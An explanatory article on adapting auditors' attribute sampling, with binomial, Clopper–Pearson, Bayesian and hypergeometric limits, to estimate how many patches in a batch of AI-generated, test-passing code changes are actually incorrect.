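# Attribute sampling from auditing as a way to estimate how many AI-generated code patches are correct

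## What is attribute sampling, and how would it apply to AI-written patches?

Attribute sampling is a method for estimating how often a yes-or-no property occurs in a large set of items by examining a random sample of them. Financial auditors use it mostly to check whether a company follows its own rules. They might draw 60 paid invoices out of many thousands, count those without a manager's approval, and use that count to work out how high the rate of unapproved invoices in the whole set could plausibly be. A software team could use the same procedure if it has received a few thousand code changes from a language model and has time to read only a few dozen. The team would count the wrong changes in the sample and use that count to calculate an upper limit on the share of wrong changes in the whole set.

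### Why a patch that passes its tests may still be wrong

A patch is a set of edits to a program's source code, usually meant to fix a bug or add a feature. On platforms such as GitHub, it typically arrives as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Most projects run automated tests on a patch before anyone reads it. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so the tests cover only the situations their writers thought of. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February 2024, and the test checks only that date. A patch that treats 2024 as a special case will pass, but the program will crash again in 2028. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it meets the software's actual requirements.

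The gap between the two can be wide. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 33 studies of how tests and people judge patches. One of those studies, covering 449 repair tasks, first ran patches through machine-generated tests, then put those that passed through a second evaluation that the repair system had not seen. Of the patches that passed the first tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 (21.8%) and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33.0%) failed the second evaluation. Newer models have long replaced both, so these rates are a poor guide to a batch written today. Letting a model revise its patches against the tests does not necessarily help. When Claude did so, the number of passing patches rose from 229 to 251, but the number of those that failed the second evaluation rose from 50 to 64. A mature project's own tests can also miss faults. In another study,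 three systems had produced 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Running all the developers' available tests, beyond the ones the benchmark normally uses, showed that 68 of the patches were faulty. That count excludes any fault that no existing test could catch.

A reviewer can catch some of the errors that tests miss, but reading a patch takes time. According to *Agentic Code Review*, review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. It no longer keeps pace with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. The AIDev dataset, from which *VeeReview* (2026) takes its sample, contains 932,791 pull requests by five such agents in 116,211 repositories.

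There are few figures for how long it takes to review a patch carefully. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an expert reviewer reported spending about five minutes on each pair of program versions, one sound and one with a planted defect. These were short standalone functions, and the reviewer knew in advance which version was supposed to be faulty. At five minutes each, 2,000 patches would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Patches to a real codebase often touch several files, and the reviewer isn't told which ones are faulty. If each took half an hour, reviewing all 2,000 would take 1,000 hours, while reviewing a sample of 60 would take 30 hours.

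### How an auditor tests a control

A control is a routine that guards against errors in a company's accounts, such as a rule that a manager must approve every invoice before payment. The governing sampling standard for auditors of US-listed companies is *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Two manuals give practical detail. *Audit sampling* (1983), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), is old but explains the choices unusually fully. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers audits of US federal agencies.

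The auditor first defines a deviation, which is an item that fails the test. The GAO gives the example "invoice not approved and initialed by an authorized individual". The auditor then defines the population, which is the set of items the conclusion will cover, and the sampling unit, which is the single item to be drawn and judged. A result applies only to the population from which the sample was drawn. The AICPA gives the example of a company that wants to know whether it bills for everything it ships. A sample of bills can't include a shipment that was never billed, so the auditor has to sample shipments.

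Before looking at any item, the auditor also sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor wants high assurance from the sample and plans no other tests of the control. It suggests that 10% or more may be reasonable when the auditor plans to rely on the control less or has other evidence, such as interviews and observation.

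Overreliance risk is the chance of relying on a control when its true deviation rate is at or above the tolerable rate. The PCAOB calls this the risk of assessing control risk too low, and mentions a range of 5% to 10% for auditors who prefer to quantify it. The GAO generally uses 10%, because its auditors learn more about the same controls from other tests. Auditors worry less about the opposite error, distrusting a control that works, because it leads to extra work, while overreliance can lead to a wrong opinion.

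The expected rate is the auditor's forecast of the true deviation rate, often based on last year's results. The closer it is to the tolerable rate, the larger the sample has to be. If the auditor believes the true rate exceeds the tolerable rate, the AICPA generally advises skipping the test and not relying on the control.

The auditor can then draw the sample by matching random numbers to invoice numbers, which gives every possible combination of invoices the same chance of selection. Taking every 200th invoice from a random starting point often works as well, unless the list has a repeating pattern. The AICPA describes a construction company's payroll that lists workers in crews of ten, each with one leader, so taking every tenth name would select either only leaders or no leaders.

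The auditor applies the same test to each item in the sample. An item that the auditor cannot examine, perhaps because the document is missing, ordinarily counts as a deviation. If an invoice was properly voided, the auditor replaces it with another randomly selected invoice and does not count it as a deviation.

The share of deviations in the sample is the best single estimate of the share in the population, but the auditor must allow for chance. In the PCAOB's example, where the tolerable rate is 5%, finding no deviations among 60 items may justify relying on the control, but two or more may be too many to justify relying on it, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. The next section explains why, using binomial formulas. The auditor also investigates the cause of each deviation, since a deliberate one calls for a wider inquiry than a careless one.

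The method described so far is statistical sampling, in which the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to measure the risk that the sample leads to a wrong conclusion. The PCAOB also permits nonstatistical sampling, in which the auditor weighs the same factors by judgment and may pick items haphazardly, without conscious bias but also without random numbers. The AICPA points out that even a random sample is nonstatistical if the auditor doesn't then calculate the risk of a wrong conclusion. According to the PCAOB, either kind can provide sufficient audit evidence, and a nonstatistical sample will ordinarily be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger.

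The difference probably matters more for patches than in an audit. An auditor also has the results of many other tests of the same accounts. Someone deciding whether to trust a batch of patches may have little other evidence, and only a statistical sample gives an upper limit that an outsider can recompute.

### The same steps for a batch of patches

Suppose a language model has written 2,000 patches, each for a different task, and all of them pass their projects' tests. The team responsible sets a tolerable rate of 5%, which is 100 wrong patches, and an overreliance risk of 5%, which means that if 100 or more patches were wrong, the team would accept the batch at most one time in twenty. The steps of the audit carry over as follows.

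| Element | Audit of invoice approvals | Review of the 2,000 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | An invoice without an authorized approval | A patch that the reviewer judges incorrect |
| Population | All invoices paid during the year | The fixed list of 2,000 test-passing patches |
| Sampling unit | One invoice, or one line on it | One patch |
| Tolerable rate | Often 5% or less, or 10% or more with other evidence | 5%, or 100 patches |
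| Expected rate | Last year's rate, adjusted for changes | The rate in an earlier review of similar patches |
| Overreliance risk | 5% to 10% | 5% |
| Selection | Random numbers matched to invoice numbers | Random numbers matched to positions on the list |
| Examination | Look for the approval on each document | Read each patch against its task, and run it where necessary |
| Item that nobody can examine | Counts as a deviation | A patch whose program no longer builds counts as a deviation |
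| Void item | Replace with another random pick | Replace an entry that contains no code change |
| Evaluation | Compare the upper limit with the tolerable rate | The same |

The tolerable rate means something different in each column. A missing approval breaches procedure, but the invoice may still be valid. The AICPA explains that auditors therefore usually tolerate a higher rate of control deviations than of misstated money. A wrong patch is like misstated money, so 5%, which is fairly strict for a control, may be lax for code. A team that maintains a payment system might want 1% and accept the much larger sample that requires.

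Attribute sampling also gives every deviation equal weight, whatever the size of the invoice. A patch that mislabels a button counts as much as one that deletes customer records. Auditors who care about amounts of money use variables sampling instead. A team that cares about severity could define a second, narrower deviation, such as "wrong in a way that could lose data", and count it separately in the same sample.

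When several controls are needed together to prevent an error, the PCAOB has auditors treat them as a single procedure, so a failure of any one is a deviation. This rule applies easily to patches: a patch has to fix the reported fault and leave the rest of the program working, and one that fails at either counts as one incorrect patch.

### What to count, and out of what

To estimate how many patches are correct, a team has to sample whole patches rather than single changed files. An auditor who wants to check prices on invoices of up to ten lines can draw whole invoices or single lines. The AICPA notes that if either would serve, lines may be more efficient, because an auditor who draws an invoice must check everything on it. Sampling single changed files might likewise be faster than sampling patches. But unlike a price, a changed file may be correct only in combination with other files.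 If a model renames a function in one file and overlooks a second file that uses the old name, the changed file looks fine but the program breaks, and the second file would not be on a list of changed files. A rate per file also cannot be turned into a rate per patch without knowing how the faulty files are spread over the patches.

The task is the better unit when a model writes many candidate patches for each task and a person or a program picks one. Users receive only the chosen patch, so the sample should estimate the share of tasks whose chosen patch is wrong. Counting all candidates would mostly measure discarded patches. Wu and colleagues, for example, describe a benchmark with 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks, or about 133 per task. Lists of candidates also reproduce the payroll problem. If a file holds ten attempts per task in order, sampling every tenth entry will select the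 same attempt for each task, perhaps always the first.

Once the unit is chosen, the batch must be defined as all the patches the model generated, those that passed the tests, or those the maintainers merged. The error rate can vary widely with this choice, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's initial patches in the 449-task study show. If each task had one patch, and failing the second evaluation meant a patch was wrong, then 50 of the 229 test-passing patches were wrong, or 21.8%. Those 50 are also 11.1% of the 449 tasks, but that is the share of tasks that ended in a wrong patch the first tests had passed, not the error rate among generated patches. If the 220 patches that failed the first tests were all wrong too, 270 of the 449 generated patches were wrong, or 60.1%. The true rate would be lower if those tests rejected some correct patches, as generated tests sometimes do. If maintainers had read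 the 229 passing patches and merged 150, including 20 of the 50 wrong ones, the error rate among merged patches would have been 13.3%.

All of these rates describe one model's work on one set of tasks, so a percentage reported without its denominator is close to useless. The choice of denominator depends on the decision. A team comparing models may want all generated patches. A team deciding whether to merge a batch mostly unread needs the patches that passed the tests, as in the batch of 2,000. A team checking code already in use can sample merged patches, though the result then reflects the human reviewers as well as the model. A sample of merged patches also can't reveal good patches that someone wrongly rejected, just as a sample of bills can't reveal unbilled shipments.

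The list of patches has to be complete and fixed before the sample is drawn. In the AICPA's example, if someone has removed a few vouchers from a filing cabinet, the auditor's conclusion covers only those still in the cabinet. Abandoned branches and deleted pull requests can leave similar gaps in a list of patches. The conclusion also doesn't cover patches the model writes after the list is fixed.

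### Does anyone audit AI patches this way?

As of December 2026, no auditing standard or published study appears to have applied audit sampling to a batch of AI-written patches. The PCAOB's standard covers account balances and classes of transactions. The nearest thing is a proposal in a practitioner's blog post from July, tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026). It recommends treating a week's pull requests from one agent workflow the way a factory treats a production lot. Someone inspects a random sample, and if the defects exceed a set number, a person reads everything left in the lot. The author cites a study of popular open-source repositories in which 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and says almost nobody in AI engineering has adopted the factory method.

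That method is closely related to audit sampling, but the factory tables start from a defect rate that the buyer will routinely accept, while an auditor starts from a rate that the sample has to rule out. A random sample from a mixed but fixed lot still supports a limit on the lot's overall error rate, although it may reveal very little about any single workflow. The warning in the tianpan.co post that mixing several workflows in one lot "destroys the statistics" is therefore too strong. The GAO gives more careful guidance for agencies with several offices. Auditors may treat the offices as one population if their controls belong to one overall system, and should consider whether they will need a separate conclusion for each office.

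Work on related problems is further along. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies factory acceptance sampling to batches of annotated data. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) certifies the share of wrong labels in four datasets to within two percentage points, and compares its procedure with one designed for financial audits. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) evaluates a finished AI product, a system that estimates free space on cargo decks. The system averaged 83.4% on 42 images against a requirement of 70%, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 71.43%, only slightly above the requirement.

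Researchers read samples of agent-written pull requests, but for purposes other than estimating how many are correct. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 717 pull requests to find the reasons for each outcome. The researchers chose how many of each to include, 353 rejected and 364 merged, so the near-even split can't be used to estimate an error rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that human review of AI output in general has no widely adopted method for deciding how many items a person needs to read.

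## How much can a few dozen reviewed patches prove?

If a team reviews 59 randomly chosen patches and all of them are correct, it can say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the batch is wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, it would need to review 299 patches and find them all correct. Both numbers assume that the reviewer's verdicts are right, an assumption that a later section drops.

### When every reviewed patch is correct

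Suppose 5% of the patches in a large batch are wrong. A randomly drawn patch has a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that two are both correct is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance that 59 are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If more than 5% of the batch is wrong, that chance is even lower. So if a team accepts a batch only when all 59 sampled patches are correct, its overreliance risk, the chance that it accepts a batch when 5% or more of the patches are wrong, is below 5%.

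More generally, if a share p of the batch is wrong, n random reviews will all be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The team sets p to its tolerable rate, writes β for its overreliance risk, and looks for the smallest n that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ β, or equivalently n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p).

| Upper limit on the error rate | Clean reviews needed at 95% confidence | Clean reviews needed at 90% confidence | Hours for 95%, at half an hour each |
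|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 22 | 15 |
| 5% | 59 | 45 | 30 |
| 2% | 149 | 114 | 75 |
| 1% | 299 | 230 | 150 |

The AICPA manual lists the same sample sizes for auditors who expect no deviations, down to a tolerable rate of 2%. Halving the tolerable rate roughly doubles the number of patches to review, while lowering the confidence level from 95% to 90% reduces it by about a quarter.

A team that has already reviewed n patches and found nothing wrong can also solve for the defect rate p, which gives an upper limit of 1 − β^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for early medical trials, which often have so few patients that none of them has the side effect of interest. At 95% confidence, 25 clean reviews give a limit of 11.3%, and 60 give 4.9%.

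The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular batch. Before anyone draws the sample, there is at most a 5% chance that the limit will be lower than the true error rate. Once the team has calculated a limit of 4.9%, the true rate is either below it or not, and the calculation doesn't give a probability for that. Assigning a probability to the true rate requires a Bayesian method, covered below.

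For a clean sample of n patches, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. It follows because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. The rule gives 5.0% for 60 clean reviews and 12.0% for 25, both slightly higher than the exact limits. It is always cautious in this way, though for ten reviews it is rather loose (30% against an exact 25.9%). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. At 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and at 99% it becomes 4.6.

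The rule is used mostly in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that did not occur in a drug's trials, and the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing the underlying bound in 1983.

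### When some of them are wrong

The same reasoning works when the reviewer finds some wrong patches. Call their number k. The upper limit is the error rate at which a sample with k or fewer wrong patches would have a probability of exactly β. For k = 1, a sample can have no wrong patches, or it can have one in any of n positions, so the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = β.

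Each wrong patch adds one more term to the left-hand side. The general term is C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n patches are wrong, and the sum runs from i = 0 to i = k. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. No simple formula gives p when k is above zero, but in Excel, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) returns the limit at 95% confidence.

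| Wrong patches found | 25 reviewed | 60 reviewed | 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 28.2% | 12.4% | 7.6% |

The AICPA's printed tables match these figures, except that two are rounded up by a tenth of a percentage point and anything over 20% is listed only as "over 20 percent".

These limits explain why, in the PCAOB's example, two deviations among 60 items may be too many for a tolerable rate of 5%, because the upper limit is 10.1%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer deviations 42% of the time, so an auditor who accepted that result would run a very high risk of overreliance. The PCAOB's example doesn't cover a single deviation, but by this calculation even one is too many. The upper limit is then 7.7%, and an auditor who accepted one deviation would be wrong 19% of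 the time if the true rate were 5%.

Statistical software can give an upper limit of 6.0% rather than 4.9% for 60 clean reviews, because a standard 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A team that only needs to know how bad the batch could be should ask for a one-sided 95% limit or the upper end of a 90% interval, which is the same number.

### The best estimate and the upper limit

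The best single estimate of the batch's error rate is still the sample rate, k/n. For three wrong patches in 60, that is 5%, or 100 patches in a batch of 2,000. The upper limit of 12.4% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the sample. The matching lower limit, with another 5% chance of error, is 1.4%. The batch could therefore plausibly contain from about 30 to about 250 wrong patches, and a report that gave only the 5% would leave out this range.

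A sample with a lower estimated error rate can also have a higher upper limit. A team that finds no incorrect patches in a sample of 25 has an estimate of 0% and an upper limit of 11.3%, while a team that finds three in a sample of 100 has an estimate of 3% and an upper limit of 7.6%. The second team therefore has the stronger case that its batch can be trusted.

Confusing the two causes trouble in medicine as well. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that when companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in the trials, they can make it look more common than it is. A team that reviewed 20 patches, found no problems and reported an error rate of 14% would be making the same mistake.

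### Why the usual margin of error fails

Most people who have taken a statistics course know a different method, called the Wald interval. It extends a multiple of the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), on either side of the sample rate p̂, where n is the sample size. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large enough sample approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

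When reviewers find no incorrect patches in the sample, the estimated error rate p̂ is zero, so the standard error is zero too. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, whether the team has reviewed five patches or five thousand. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a 20-question benchmark in which language models use tools to type out strings of letters. Some of the intervals have zero width, and others extend below 0% or above 100%.

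A sample with one wrong patch is arguably more dangerous, because the answer looks reasonable. For one wrong patch in 60, the Wald method gives a one-sided upper limit of 4.4%, while the correct figure is 7.7%. A team that relied on the Wald limit and had a tolerable rate of 5% would accept the batch. It would accept 19% of batches whose true error rate is 5%, when it intended to accept only 5% of them.

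There is also no simple sample size above which the standard (Wald) confidence interval becomes reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its accuracy varies erratically and that the usual textbook advice on when to trust it is misleading.

### Choosing between the better intervals

For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate error rate instead of the sample rate, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the sample contains no errors. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian method that starts from a neutral assumption about the error rate. Both are usually narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval, and two recent simulation studies compare all three for AI evaluation.

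Bowyer and colleagues tested how often each kind of interval contains the true success rate, which is called its coverage. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even with 100 items, Wald intervals meant to have 95% coverage reached only 92.5%. Wilson intervals, and Bayesian ones that treated every rate as equally likely beforehand, came close to the target at all sizes. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

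Most success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100% are far from the ones that matter in an audit. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used 12 fixed pass rates, seven of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. Samples ranged from 15 to 100 items, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination. All the intervals had a target coverage of 95%.

| Interval | Average coverage | Coverage at n = 15 | Lowest coverage in any combination | Average width, in percentage points |
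|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and got a similar ranking, though the Wald interval did better there, at 90.6%. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data.

That is good advice for reporting a benchmark score, but probably not for deciding whether to accept a batch. Both studies tested two-sided intervals, so they counted intervals that were too high and too low as the same kind of miss. For a team deciding on a batch, only a limit that is too low leads to overreliance. One-sided limits are also harder to get right. *Evaluating alternative one-sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) explains that the distribution of a sample proportion is skewed,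 and that the errors at the two ends of a two-sided interval can partly cancel out.

If every reviewed patch is clean, the one-sided 95% limit falls to 5% after 59 reviews with Clopper–Pearson, 52 with Wilson and only 38 with Jeffreys. But if the true rate is exactly 5%, a sample of 38 will be clean 14.2% of the time, nearly three times the overreliance risk that the team chose. The risk is 6.9% with 52 reviews and 4.8% with 59, just under the intended 5%, so there is little reason to call Clopper–Pearson too cautious in this case. Its limit is the right one for accepting a batch, and Wilson's is a sensible choice for a chart.

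### What a prior adds

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible error rate seemed before the review, and then updates it with the results. For yes-or-no data, the usual prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work much like the numbers of wrong and correct patches in an imaginary earlier review. After a real review of *n* patches with *k* wrong, the updated parameters are *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*.

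A Bayesian estimate gives the probability that the batch's error rate is below a given level, which a Clopper–Pearson interval can't provide. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, 60 reviews that find no errors imply a 96% probability that the error rate is below 5% and a 46% probability that it is below 1%. A team can also use the prior to include what it already knows, such as the result of last month's review.

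The drawback is that when the sample is small, the result can depend mostly on the prior. For each of four priors, the table shows the error rate that the batch has a 95% probability of being below if the reviewers find no wrong patches. The pessimistic prior is equivalent to having already reviewed ten patches and found two wrong, and the optimistic prior to having reviewed a hundred and found one wrong.

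| Starting assumption | 25 clean reviews | 60 clean reviews | 300 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Clopper–Pearson, for comparison) | 11.3% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 10.9% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys (a = ½, b = ½) | 7.3% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Pessimistic (a = 2, b = 8) | 13.2% | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| Optimistic (a = 1, b = 99) | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

For the same 25 correct patches, the limits range from 2.4% to 13.2%, depending on the prior. For 300, they are all between 0.6% and 1.5%. The optimistic prior gives a limit of 3.0% before any review, so a team using it with a tolerable rate of 5% could accept the batch without reviewing anything. Even the Jeffreys prior, which sounds neutral, lowers the limit for a clean sample by more than a third because it puts a lot of weight on rates very close to 0% and 100%.

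Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior for this reason. They acknowledge that an informative prior can narrow the interval, but warn that the choice of prior may be arbitrary. They also tested the uniform prior when it matched reality poorly, drawing true success rates from narrower ranges centered on about 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. This is reassuring about the uniform prior, but the test doesn't cover starting with too much confidence, which is the mistake that would lead a team to accept a bad batch.

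A team that bases its prior on a real earlier review should say how many patches that review covered and how similar they were to the new ones. It should also give the Clopper–Pearson limit, so that readers who don't share the prior can see what the new sample shows by itself.

### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

The formulas so far treat the batch as infinitely large. In a real batch, each patch the reviewer finds correct slightly raises the share of wrong patches among those still unread. A clean sample is therefore a little less likely than (1 − p)ⁿ, which makes it slightly stronger evidence that few patches are wrong.

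The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without putting anything back. If D of the N patches in a batch are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n is clean is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

In a batch of 200, a tolerable rate of 5% means ten wrong patches. The chance that a random sample misses all ten is 5.2% for 50 reviews and 4.9% for 51, so 51 clean reviews are enough to bring it below 5%, compared with 59 for an infinite batch. A batch of 500 needs 56, and a batch of 2,000 needs 58.

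A small batch needs fewer reviews because each correct patch the reviewer removes noticeably raises the share of wrong ones among the rest. In the batch of 200, after the reviewer has read 50 correct patches, the chance that the next one is wrong has risen from 5% to 6.7%. In the batch of 2,000, with 100 wrong patches, reading 59 correct ones raises it only from 5% to 5.2%. The odds there are almost the same on every draw, as they would be in a batch of two million. In an AICPA example that expects a deviation rate of 1%, the sample size is 64 for a population of 100, 87 for 500, 92 for 2,000, and 93 for both 5,000 and 100,000.

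For the same reason, a rule such as "review one patch in ten" makes little sense. In a batch of 200, it means 20 reviews, and if they are all clean, as many as 26 patches (13%) could still be wrong. In a batch of 2,000, it means 200 reviews, and if they are all clean, the limit is 28 patches (1.4%).

Batch size does matter when the sample covers a large part of the batch. *Missing data as data* gives the example of asking a city's residents about burglaries. Hearing of none from 99% of them is much better evidence that there were none than hearing of none from 10%. A reviewer who has read 190 of 200 patches knows nearly everything about the batch. The hypergeometric formula accounts for this. The binomial formula doesn't, which can only make its limit for a clean sample too high.

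The hypergeometric limit needs only a random sample from a fixed list. It holds however the wrong patches are spread, even if they all come from one type of code.

### What a small sample cannot rule out

To bring the limit down to 1% in a batch of 2,000, a team needs 277 clean reviews, or about 139 hours at half an hour each. For 0.1%, the formula for an infinite batch gives 2,995 reviews, which is more than the number of patches in the batch. The exact formula gives 1,553, the number of clean reviews needed to rule out two or more wrong patches (two is 0.1% of 2,000). Ruling out even one wrong patch takes 1,900.

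A few dozen reviews usually won't find rare errors either. If 20 of the 2,000 patches are wrong, a random sample of 60 will miss all of them 54% of the time. If two are wrong, it will miss both 94% of the time.

Kaur works through the same problem for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get an AI model to produce harmful output. The paper measures evidence by how much more likely a result is under one hypothesis than under another. By this measure, 60 clean reviews provide much less evidence when the error rates being compared are low. Such a sample is about 26 times as likely if the error rate is 5% as it is if the rate is 10%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.35 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, and 1.03 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is practically no evidence for the lower rate.

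Finding a wrong patch is still informative at these low rates. Finding exactly one in the sample of 60 is nearly twice as likely if the error rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%. Kaur finds the same asymmetry in AI evaluations, where a clean result is the stronger evidence when failures are common, but a single observed failure is stronger when the failure rate is below a certain level. With 60 reviews and two hypotheses that differ by a factor of two, a single failure becomes the stronger evidence below an error rate of roughly 1.2%.

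The limit is no lower for a rare but serious kind of error than for errors in general. Suppose a reviewer finds no patch among the 60 that could delete customer data. The upper limit on such patches is again 4.9%, or about 95 in the batch, even if everyone believes the real number is close to zero. The limit is higher for part of the batch. If 12 of the 60 patches are database changes and all 12 are correct, the limit for database changes is 22%.

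The same arithmetic applies to the much larger samples used in medical research. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who had received an inhaled painkiller and look for signs of liver damage. If none had shown any, the researchers could have put the risk below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases from other causes, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not received the drug.

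For the rarest harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence, including tests designed to provoke the failure. Auditors also have alternatives to sampling. In one AICPA example, a company has bought $2 million of fixed assets, and five purchases account for $1.6 million of that. The auditor may examine all five and consider sampling only for the 400 smaller ones. A team worried about data loss could similarly review every patch that touches code that deletes records. If 40 of its 2,000 patches do, reading them all would take about 20 hours and leave no sampling error for that group.

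## How many patches should be reviewed, and when may the review stop?

For a tolerable rate of 5% and an overreliance risk of 5%, the smallest plan is to review 59 patches and accept the batch only if all of them are correct. This often isn't the best plan, because the team would reject a batch 45% of the time even if only 1% of its patches were wrong, well below the tolerable rate. The team can reject such batches less often by reviewing more patches and allowing for a few wrong ones, or by reviewing in stages. Either way, it has to set the stopping rules before anyone reads the first patch.

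### Fixed plans

A fixed plan has a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the most wrong patches the sample can contain for the team to still accept the batch. The binomial formula gives the smallest sample size for each acceptance number. GAO auditors can look up these sizes in a table that uses 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%.

| Wrong patches allowed | GAO table, 90% confidence | Binomial minimum, 90% confidence | Binomial minimum, 95% confidence |
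|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 78 | 77 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 132 | 153 |
| 4 | 158 | 158 | 181 |

The GAO's figures are right, except that the sample size in the second row is one item larger than necessary. A separate GAO table, for testing whether transactions comply with a law, lists 58 items for 95% confidence. The formula gives 59, but 58 clean items still provide 94.9% confidence.

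The GAO also lets a failed sample support a weaker conclusion. An auditor who finds one deviation among 45 items can't rely on the control as planned. But a second table, for a tolerable rate of 10%, allows one deviation in 45, so the auditor may rate the risk as moderate instead of low and do more testing of other kinds. With two deviations, the auditor has to rate the risk as high. A team could similarly decide in advance to run extra tests on the whole batch before merging it if one of 45 patches is wrong, and to read every patch if two are.

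On the GAO's sample form, the auditor enters the definition of a deviation, the sample size and the acceptance number before selecting any items. Anyone who copies the form should correct the footnote that defines a result as acceptable if the number of deviations is *less than* the acceptance number. The wording should be "no more than", because otherwise a plan with an acceptance number of zero could never produce an acceptable result.

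Large audit firms mostly choose the plan with the smallest sample. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts of six international firms, including the Big Four. Of the five that gave numbers for tests of controls, four always plan for zero deviations and one plans for zero or one. Their tolerable deviation rates range from 5% to 10%, and they mostly use 90% or 95% confidence. With zero planned deviations, these settings give samples of 22 to 59 items.

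A team shouldn't copy the lower end of that range. Twenty-two clean reviews would show, with 90% confidence, only that fewer than 10% of the patches in the batch are wrong. The PCAOB warns auditors against borrowing risk levels from other fields, and the same caution applies to borrowing them from audits, because auditors back up each sample with other tests.

### The cost of rejecting a good batch

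An operating characteristic curve shows how likely a plan is to accept a batch at each error rate. The table gives points on the curves of four plans, all with an overreliance risk of 5%.

| True error rate | 59 reviews, none wrong | 93 reviews, up to 1 wrong | 124 reviews, up to 2 wrong | 181 reviews, up to 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 96% |
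| 2% | 30% | 44% | 55% | 70% |
| 3% | 17% | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The plans offer the same protection against a bad batch but differ in how often they reject a good one. An auditor who rejects a good control only has to do some extra testing, but a team that rejects a good batch of 2,000 patches could have much more work to do. Suppose the team reads every patch in a rejected batch, which takes 1,000 hours. If 1% of the patches are wrong, the plan with 59 reviews will take about 460 hours on average, because the team will read everything 45% of the time. The plan with 93 reviews will take about 270 hours, and the one with 181 about 120. So if the team expects an error rate near 1%, planning 61 more hours of review reduces the average total by about 340 hours. If the team can throw away a rejected batch and have the model try again, the smallest plan may well take the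 least review time.

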